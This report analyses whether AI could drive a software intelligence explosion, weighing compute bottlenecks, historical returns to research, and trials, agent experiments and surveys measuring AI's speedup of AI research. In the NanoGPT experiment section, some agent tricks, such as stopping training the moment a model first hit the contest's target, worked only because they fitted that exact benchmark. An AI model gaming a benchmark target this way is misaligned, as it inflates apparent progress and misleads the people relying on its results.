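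### The compute objection and Davidson's replies

The research group Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. It took σ = 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing, and that value puts the ceiling at about five. Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates for other industries imply ceilings from 2 to about 100. He thinks nearly all of these ceilings are too low for AI research.

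The estimates of σ come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. An explosion would multiply thinking by thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. Most estimates also look only a year or so ahead. Over longer periods σ seems to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that use more of whatever is plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. This may be optimistic, since finding a better way to run experiments could itself take many experiments.

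The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would become smarter and faster too. Eight people who work in AI research guessed what would happen if a company's research staff went from all being as good as its median employee to all being as good as its best. Their median answer was that progress would be six times as fast. That improvement alone would exceed a ceiling of five, though the figure is only a guess by eight people. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, because good researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop the failures early. The objection also requires that compute limit every route to better AI. Companies may not need many large experiments if, for example, they can make a lot of progress by building better tools around existing models.

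Davidson's most important reply, which he and Eth had already given, is that better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If the CES formula uses experiments instead of compute as an input, doubling software efficiency doubles both inputs. That doubles the speed of research at any value of σ, so the ceiling disappears.

A sceptic can answer that researchers learn most from "near-frontier" experiments, such as those using at least 1% as much compute as the company's largest training run, and that these experiments need more compute as companies train more ambitious models. Davidson replies that such experiments should already have become scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

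But some evidence supports the sceptics. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and ran some small tests. They found that the largest advances couldn't simply be scaled up from smaller versions, and that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. If that remains true, the number of useful experiments will grow more slowly than software efficiency.

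Eth and Davidson's earlier report assumed σ = 1. Davidson now thinks this is probably a little too high and puts σ between 0.83 and 1, which makes the ceiling at least 32. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. He also says that the ceiling would make little difference early on, while AI supplies 10 to 1,000 times as much thinking as people do. But by his own formula, a thousand times the thinking makes research about 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83, compared with 32 times at σ = 1, so the shortage of compute would already have cut the speed by about two-thirds.

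### How scarce is compute today?

The calculations above give compute and thinking equal weight. In the LessWrong discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one commenter objected that this makes an important assumption about how scarce compute is now. In one example, a company has as many chips as a real one but only one researcher, who is of average ability and thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person. If the weights are equal at that starting point and σ is low, the formula implies that billions of superintelligences could make progress only about four times as fast as this researcher. Real companies with human researchers are already much faster than that. If the starting point is instead a full research team whose only computer is a man with an abacus, the formula implies that a warehouse of modern chips would barely help them.

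Davidson answers that equal weights would be wrong for Bob. Bob can't use the chips he already has, so another chip is worth nothing to him and w, the weight on compute, should be close to zero. Real AI companies pay very high salaries and their researchers still ask for more compute, so additional researchers and additional compute must both be valuable.

This seems right, but "both are valuable" is consistent with a wide range of weights. At σ = 0.8, a weight of 0.2 on compute gives a ceiling of 625, and a weight of 0.8 gives a ceiling of 2.4. Two people who agree on σ could therefore still disagree more than 200-fold about how fast research could go.

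The commenter also argued from history. Since AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, while research labour has grown by three or four. If the two were strong complements, compute should by now be so plentiful that companies hardly want any more of it, but they keep buying it. Davidson found this persuasive and moved further towards a high σ.

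The argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Companies have spent much of their extra compute on bigger training runs, so the number of near-frontier experiments they can run has grown much less than their compute. Another commenter pointed out that chips have become far cheaper while wages have risen, which would shift the ratio of chips to researchers even if the two were fairly strong complements. Judging how complementary they are therefore requires comparing the change in the ratio with the change in prices. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Their results range from near-perfect complements to substitutes.

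Davidson thinks another of the commenter's thought experiments is the best argument against the near-frontier version. Suppose OpenAI's chips were taken over by aliens whose brains work ten times as slowly as ours and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. They would probably make progress about ten times as slowly. It would then be a strange coincidence if researchers ten times as fast as ours, and all as good as our best, made almost no difference. A sceptic can accept the coincidence, but would have to explain why the benefits of better researchers run out at roughly the human level.

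### Training time

A training run that takes 100 days on a company's chips takes that long whether ten people or ten million AI systems are waiting for the result. Extra researchers can help only by finding a more efficient way to train the next model.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that retraining would slow an explosion without blocking it, because a company can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its training runs. If efficiency quadruples between generations, the company could train the next model with twice as much effective compute in half the time, instead of four times as much in the same time. If the first run took 100 days, the next would take 50, then 25 and so on, and an endless series of runs would take 200 days in total.

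Retraining still delays the explosion substantially. In Forethought's spreadsheet model, an explosion that begins with a 100-day training run takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other assumptions are very extreme. If the first run takes 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long as it would without retraining, and at least seven months.

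Experiments also have to run one after another when each depends on the result of the last. Davidson accepts that this could limit progress even if compute were plentiful, but he doubts that the limit would be low, because no other science has reached a point where adding researchers became useless. However, none of those sciences has had its workforce multiplied by a million.

Training data may also take time to produce. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* points out that AI companies now get much of their best data from people, by paying experts or having models reproduce software that people wrote. An AI that is better than the experts has to make its own data. Forethought expects this to slow an explosion but not stop it, because models can already learn to outperform people by trial and error on tasks that a computer can check.

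### Capability and efficiency

In all these arguments, AI supplies as much thinking as research can use. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines when that would happen. In his model, research tasks are complements, and AI takes on a growing share of them (capability) and completes more of them per chip (efficiency).

Take a laboratory with 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. AI can do half the tasks, and σ is 0.5. Because people have to do the other half, the laboratory produces only as much research as 360 people who could do everything. Tadepalli's formula then gives:

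| Change | Research output, in human researchers |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| AI becomes ten times as efficient | 396 |
| AI can do 90% of tasks | 1,000 |
| Both | 5,263 |

Greater efficiency alone hardly helps, because human work was already limiting output. Even with infinite efficiency, output would not exceed 400. Greater capability alone helps more at first, because it lets people concentrate on the few tasks that still need them, but it adds no workers. The laboratory has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers in total, so automating the last 10% of tasks would gain it nothing until each chip could do more work.

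For self-sustaining acceleration, both have to improve fast enough to make up for diminishing research returns. Suppose a 1% advance in AI technology raises efficiency by η per cent and shrinks the share of tasks that need people by μ per cent. If r is the return to research for the technology as a whole, Tadepalli's two conditions are

r × η > 1 and r × μ > 1 − σ.

The first condition resembles the one for the software loop in the earlier models, and the second is new. With r at 1.3 and η at 1, efficiency improves fast enough, but if σ is 0.6, μ must also be above 0.31. At μ = 0.2, the people doing the remaining tasks eventually limit research, however much efficiency improves. A very high μ can't make up for a low η either. In Tadepalli's calibration, efficiency is more likely than μ to fall short.

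In this model, the last task is never automated, but an explosion can still happen because the share of tasks that needs people keeps shrinking. An explosion is harder to get in models where that share is fixed. If it were fixed at 5%, research could never exceed 400 times what the people would produce alone at σ = 0.5, or about 72 times at σ = 0.3. A laboratory could still do an enormous amount of research before reaching either limit.

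Tadepalli leaves out experimental and training compute, so his conditions do not address the compute objection. He also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely more efficient, which may understate its contribution.

### When a bottleneck stops an acceleration

A similar condition applies to experiments. Suppose AI already does all the thinking, and a 1% improvement in software increases the amount of thinking by 1% and the number of useful experiments the same chips can run by *e*%, where *e* is between 0 and 1. If σ is below 1, experiments eventually limit the pace of research, and acceleration continues only if r × *e* is above 1. With r = 1.3, *e* has to be above 0.77. If every experiment always needs the same number of chips for the same length of time, *e* is zero, and the acceleration must end however high r is.

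At σ = 1, with equal weights, acceleration requires r × (1 + *e*)/2 to be above 1. If *e* is zero, r has to be above 2, so compute can stop an acceleration even when the formula has no ceiling. If σ is above 1, AI can eventually replace experiments with thinking, and an r above 1 is enough again.

The dispute between Davidson and the sceptics is therefore largely about *e*. If the compute needed for ordinary experiments falls as fast as software improves, *e* would be 1. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, and companies keep training larger models, it could be close to zero. An elasticity from manufacturing can't settle the value of *e*, because a factory that makes a better washing machine doesn't thereby make its own machinery cheaper to run.

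If the acceleration ends, how much progress comes before then depends on β, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the next doubling of software efficiency would take six months at the present speed of research, and AI immediately raises that speed to a ceiling of 16 times its present level. The doubling then takes 11 days. If β is 1, the first five doublings take just under a year in total, but the tenth alone takes 16 years. If β is 0.25, all ten take about nine months.

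## What the historical record says about returns to AI research

Whether the software loop accelerates depends mostly on the return to research, r, and on how well more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Theory cannot determine either quantity, so economists have tried to estimate both from the record of past research.

### Falling research productivity

The best-known study is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They compared research effort with its results across several industries and found that a given number of researchers produced less and less growth. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of computer chip density every two years. By the time of the study, maintaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

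The 18-fold increase in research effort implies a high r. It amounts to about four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore brought roughly five doublings of density, so r was about 5 even though ideas were getting harder to find.

Returns to research were much lower in the American economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15% a year, while productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an r of about 0.27, while Bloom and colleagues estimate 0.32.

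Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalysed the American productivity data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got a similar figure, about 0.25. But they could not show that research effort had affected productivity at all, because a model in which effort made no difference fitted the data almost as well (p = 0.13).

It is hard to separate λ (how well researchers work in parallel) from β (how quickly ideas get harder to find), partly because the two data series both rise smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974. For this purpose, 67 years of data carry about as much information as three independent observations. The ratio of the two parameters, r, is easier to estimate. But even a good estimate of r from such data doesn't determine how quickly an acceleration would build or fade, because that depends on β.

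### Estimates for software

Software is a closer match for AI research, and Erdil and colleagues estimated r in five areas of software. The ranges below cover 90% of the probability.

| Field | r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Authors of papers |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Authors of papers |
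| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Authors of papers |
| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Authors of papers |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but the one below it, for Stockfish, has by far the best data. Stockfish's developers publish its playing strength and the number of tests they run each day, which gave the study 255 measurements of progress between 2013 and 2024. For each of the other fields, the study had only a single average rate of progress. The highest estimate in the table, for SAT solvers, depends on a rough comparison. Erdil and colleagues took one paper's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware and combined it with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

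The chess data also show a weakness in the usual way of estimating r for AI, which is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, as in the productivity example above. For Stockfish, this gives 55% divided by 23%, or 2.4, while fitting the whole series gives 0.83. The shortcut works only if progress and effort have both been growing steadily for some time, and Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions.

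Eth and Davidson give the vision estimate more weight than the other four, because image recognition is closest to present-day AI. They also cite preliminary work at Epoch AI suggesting that r for language models is at least as high. From this and other evidence they conclude that r is probably above one. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives their range as 1 to 4, and lists a later estimate for language models by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

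Eth and Davidson think that efficiency figures understate progress because they miss advances that let AI do something new. For example, training a language model to follow instructions made it far more useful without making it much cheaper to train. If such advances also make AI a better researcher, the loop's r is higher than the measured r.

### What counts as research effort

Estimating r requires deciding whose work produced the progress. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because so many kinds of research had contributed to it, from electric generators to LEDs. AI has the same problem because its progress draws on work at the leading companies, at universities and among chip designers, and on ever larger experiments.

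Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, provide the most widely used measure of progress. They estimate that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Dividing that rate by three measures of effort that Tadepalli collects gives very different results:

| Measure of research effort | Growth per year | Implied r |
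|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.2-fold | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's staff since late 2022 | 2.3-fold | 1.2 |
| Staff and experimental compute, weighted by spending | 3.2-fold | 0.9 |

The first row supports an optimistic view of returns to research, and the last row a sceptical one. Whole-sector counts grow slowly because they start from a large base, and they include many people who never work on frontier models. Company headcounts leave out the people whose outside research the companies use. They also cover only the last few years, whereas the efficiency estimate goes back to 2012.

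Counting compute as research effort weakens the case for a software explosion in two ways. It lowers r to slightly below one, and it implies that a company with a fixed stock of chips can increase only the rest of its research effort.

The measure of progress is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for recent years that range from a 1.5-fold gain a year for small-scale pretraining to a tenfold gain a year for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples every year, r is 0.37 under the first estimate and 2.1 under the second.

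### Four companies and two answers

The importance of compute depends on whether thinking can replace it. Whitfill and Wu tried to find out by studying how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year.

The method estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, from how much compute per employee rose as compute became much cheaper relative to wages over those years. The two are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

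When the second input is research compute, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Compute and thinking are then good substitutes, and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. When the second input is instead the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest training runs, the estimate is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

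Both answers come from the fact that companies put a growing share of their research spending into compute. Chips became cheaper over this time, but training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. If compute is measured by raw quantity, companies spent more on it as its price fell, as people do with substitutes, but if it is measured in frontier-sized experiments, they spent more as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without it.

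The data cannot show which description is right. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they used for research each year, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of its training runs, so the assumption keeps that number constant for eleven years, even though the calculation is meant to show how companies adjust it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their second result badly wrong.

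The ratio itself is in doubt. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% went to experiments, broadly defined. Experiments therefore used about nine times as much compute as final training runs, rather than a third as much. An error in the ratio would do no harm if it were the same every year, but there is little reason to think it is.

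The study also treats all employees as interchangeable. The companies could hire more researchers, but not researchers who think a hundred times as fast. Their spending is therefore weak evidence of how such researchers would use scarce compute, and neither estimate of σ deserves much weight.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

Every estimate of r for language models so far assumes that an algorithmic improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training old and new kinds of model side by side.

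Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" tested recent improvements by removing them one at a time from small models. Most of them individually made training less than twice as efficient, and all those tested came to less than tenfold combined. Including improvements that could not be tested, such as better data, the total was still below a hundredfold.

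The explanation seems to be scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Training on more data relative to the size of the model reduced it by a further factor of 3.7, and all other changes together by only 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,400-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

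In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show why this matters for an explosion:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, capability (C) is training compute (T) multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the algorithms (A). If A is 10 and T is 100, C is 1,000. Making the algorithms ten times better raises C to 10,000. Making them ten times better again changes nothing, because A is now larger than T and the company lacks the compute to use the improvement. If it then doubles its compute, C rises to 40,000.

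The same formula shows how historical estimates can overstate algorithmic progress. If A is already far above T, doubling compute quadruples capability, which is two doublings. An economist who assumes that capability is A × T will credit one of the two to the discovery of better algorithms, when the existing algorithms just work better at the larger scale.

Real measurements show something similar. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a series of ever larger modern models improves by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, but has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

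The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold figure comes from extending a trend line far beyond that size. Ho and colleagues had looked for this scale dependence in the published record and found it negligible. But the newer models in that record are usually also larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate, so the controlled comparison is probably the better guide. However, it stops in 2023 and leaves out the later gains from training models to reason.

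A company with a fixed stock of chips could still get more than the small-scale gains. An explosion would presumably start at a company with some of the largest clusters in the world, and if that company discovered the next Transformer, it would get the full benefit at that scale straight away. It would miss out on the further growth in that benefit as clusters expand, and on any algorithm that helps only at scales it cannot reach.

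Small-scale progress can be fast when people aim for it. In the public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level, entrants cut the training time about 32-fold. Some of that speedup came from making better use of the chip, which Gundlach and colleagues do not count. Still, it suggests that the slow progress they found at small scale partly reflects a lack of effort.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

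Cunningham and colleagues combine the available numbers to test whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. In their model, it can if r times the response of capability to better software times the response of research to capability is greater than one.

They set r at 1, on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores into one number per model. Across past models, doubling the training compute added about 4.5 points. If better algorithms raise ECI the same way more compute does, gaining one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if that one-point gain also makes research at least 15% more productive.

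They test this by comparing two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have taken an almost twelvefold gain.

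The fourfold figure is almost certainly too high. It is the engineers' own estimate, and research also needs experiments, so a more productive engineer speeds up the whole by less. But the conclusion is sensitive to r, as the same calculation with other published estimates shows:

| Estimate of r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 0.83 (chess) | 19% |
| 1 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
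| 1.44 (computer vision) | 11% |
| 1.89 (language models) | 8% |

Using the estimate for language models, a gain of 9% would be enough. The gain per point can also have risen recently without this showing in an average over 16 points. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last five points, each of those points added about 14%. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

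However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and algorithms are not improving that fast, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher.

Under the calibration's central assumptions, the loop was not sustaining itself, but this conclusion is fairly weak because a moderate error would be enough to reverse it.

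### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli gets a more favourable result from much the same history. He estimates returns for two kinds of AI improvement, in the amount of research AI does per chip (efficiency) and in the share of research tasks it can do at all (capability). His model requires both returns to be above one.

The efficiency return is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The denominator is the growth of staff at leading AI companies. The numerator is an average of four rates of progress, half of it based on how quickly the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen. Used on their own, the four rates would give very different answers:

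| Measure of efficiency progress | Implied efficiency return |
|---|---|
| Cost of running models, after allowing for better hardware | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image-recognition models | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 0.10 |

The return is a little above one on three of the measures and 0.10 on the last, which helps pull the average down close to one. The last measure counts only the small part of Gundlach and colleagues' total that remains after they set aside the gains that grow with scale. A company with a large fixed cluster could still benefit from some of those gains, so 0.10 is probably too pessimistic.

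Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. He starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. To convert the horizon into a share of research, he uses METR's test tasks to estimate how much work consists of long tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining work.

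That 60% is based on 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of them 18.5 hours. If he fits the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour, the capability return drops to about 1.4. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much research lacks. The capability return in this model is probably above one, but the 3.45 estimate is unreliable.

When Tadepalli draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns exceed one in 49% of draws. This figure describes how the published estimates are spread, given his choice of ranges and weights, and he says it is not the probability of an explosion. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

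The two calibrations conflict less than they seem to. They start from almost the same return to research, 1 in one case and 1.07 in the other, but consider different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model speeds up research now, while people still do essential parts of it. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run, after AI has taken over nearly all the tasks. Doubling AI's efficiency would then almost double research, whereas today it may add very little because people are the bottleneck. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak for an intelligence explosion in 2026 but strong enough a few years later.

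Cunningham and colleagues also count experimental compute as part of research effort, but Tadepalli's model omits it. Including it would lower his 49% figure if experiments and thinking are complements.

### The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index

If the feedback loop were already accelerating AI progress, the acceleration should eventually show up in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI reported in its 11 November newsletter that this score was above the earlier trend, and within days OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it.

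Five points is a little over four months of progress at the earlier rate. Two companies reached the same level at almost the same time, so the score is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But progress on the index comes in jumps when companies release major models, so it will take several more releases to tell whether the trend has become steeper.

The index's steady trend up to September is another reason to doubt that a fourfold gain for engineers meant a fourfold gain for research. Software has accounted for roughly half of the index's growth. If AI had made algorithmic progress four times as fast, and compute had kept growing as before, the index should have been climbing by about 35 points a year, but it showed no such acceleration. This evidence is not conclusive, because there is a delay between faster research and the release of a better model, so a speed-up in the spring of 2026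 might only have begun to show by the autumn.

A steeper trend would not prove that the loop sustains itself either, because the index would also rise faster if companies bought chips faster or spent more on data. Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. An analyst would have to subtract these contributions to isolate the loop's effect, but there are few public figures on the training compute of models released since 2024.

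### What past data cannot separate

Even perfect historical records would not fully separate the effects of more researchers, more chips and larger models on AI progress, because companies increased all three at the same time. No leading company has gone several years with a fixed stock of chips and a rapidly growing research staff, as would happen in a software explosion.

It is also hard to separate cause from effect, because research produces progress, but rapid progress may also attract people to a field. Erdil and colleagues point out that this could bias their chess estimate in either direction. The usual remedy is to find something that changed the amount of research for reasons unrelated to the field's progress, but they could not find a suitable example.

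Humans did nearly all the research in these records, and AI agents may run into diminishing returns sooner than humans, as they do in the apple-picking model. Companies could help by publishing what they spend on running AI agents that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this spending.

Experiments could separate some of these effects. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then compare their progress. Varying the amount of AI labour would cost less than reassigning people. A company could also ask its research managers, at even lower cost, how much faster they would work with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

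## Experiments and reports on how much AI speeds up AI research

The historical record mostly covers research done by people. To find out how much AI now speeds up research, researchers have run randomised trials, set AI agents to work alone, surveyed technical staff and examined AI companies' internal data. Most of these studies measure uplift, which is how many times as much work a person or team gets done with AI as without it.

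### Randomised trials with programmers

METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. But the gap of about 40 percentage points between what people believed and what was measured still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

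METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that developers who had been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

The true speedup was probably larger, because the trial lost many of the tasks that AI helps with most. Between 30% and 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

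METR is now changing the design and could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from holding back tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. Randomised trials, the strongest kind of evidence, have therefore become harder to run as AI has become more useful. Neither trial took place inside an AI company, where much of the work is designing and running experiments.

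### Agents working alone

Other experiments test whether agents can do research by themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner set agents to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again. The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, even on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

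For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the researchers closed 20%.

The agents could test and revise their ideas, but the researchers had to submit theirs untested. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of it is luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. These differences may not matter to a company deciding how to spend its money, though, because an agent costs about $4 an hour in model use (not counting chips for the experiments), compared with $150 for the researchers.

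Human guidance didn't help either. Thirty runs that each started from a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had still chosen the failures and the tests, and this mattered because the agents' gains did not generalise when they had only one benchmark to improve.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also report, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, that agents outperformed human researchers. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

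### How far an agent's money goes

Agents look less impressive on a problem that people have already worked on intensively. In July, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to GPT-2's level as fast as possible. METR wanted to measure an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than people only below this budget.

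METR first estimated what progress costs when people do the work. It interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model judge how much effort each record had taken. Together, these rough methods suggested about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or around $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each and five days to improve on the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds.

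The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that survived retesting. The best two were GPT-5.5, which made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster. At METR's estimated rate, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000. The expenditure horizons depend heavily on that rate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon for GPT-5.5 |
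|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents because experiments made up 70–90% of their costs in most runs, while the human figure covers only labour. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the agents cheaper but probably wouldn't raise the largest speedup they could find.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Those acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, but described most of the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. A few tricks, such as stopping training the moment a model first reached the contest's target, worked only because they fitted that exact target.

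For the human contributors in the study, the cost of a 1% speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which suggests that β was close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Contributors also needed little compute. The two METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000–4,000 on compute across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". But the contest was to train a tiny model in under two minutes, whereas a frontier company can spend millions of dollars finding out whether one idea works at full scale.

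The results of the two experiments are reasonably consistent. Agents can try a hundred methods with little effort, which helps a lot when a problem still has easy improvements left and a computer can score the results. People and earlier agents had already found many of the easy improvements on NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the tests that AI companies publish with their models. The models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

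### Research judgement

Researchers also have to decide which ideas deserve an experiment, and the evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

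In August 2026 Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which a model picks the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would often score between 45% and 55%, and occasionally 60%, so the test is too small to show that judgement got worse between August and November. The scores show no improvement either, even though the newer models were much better at mathematics and programming.

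Both test results could be right, because choosing the next step in a project already under way may be easier than choosing between two projects that nobody has started. Choosing between projects could matter more for the software loop, because a bad project can waste months of compute.

### What technical workers report

Surveys are cheaper than experiments and can cover much more of the job. METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics and founders between February and April. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR worded the question.

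The difference arises because people do different work when they have AI. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but without AI the researcher wouldn't have built one at all.

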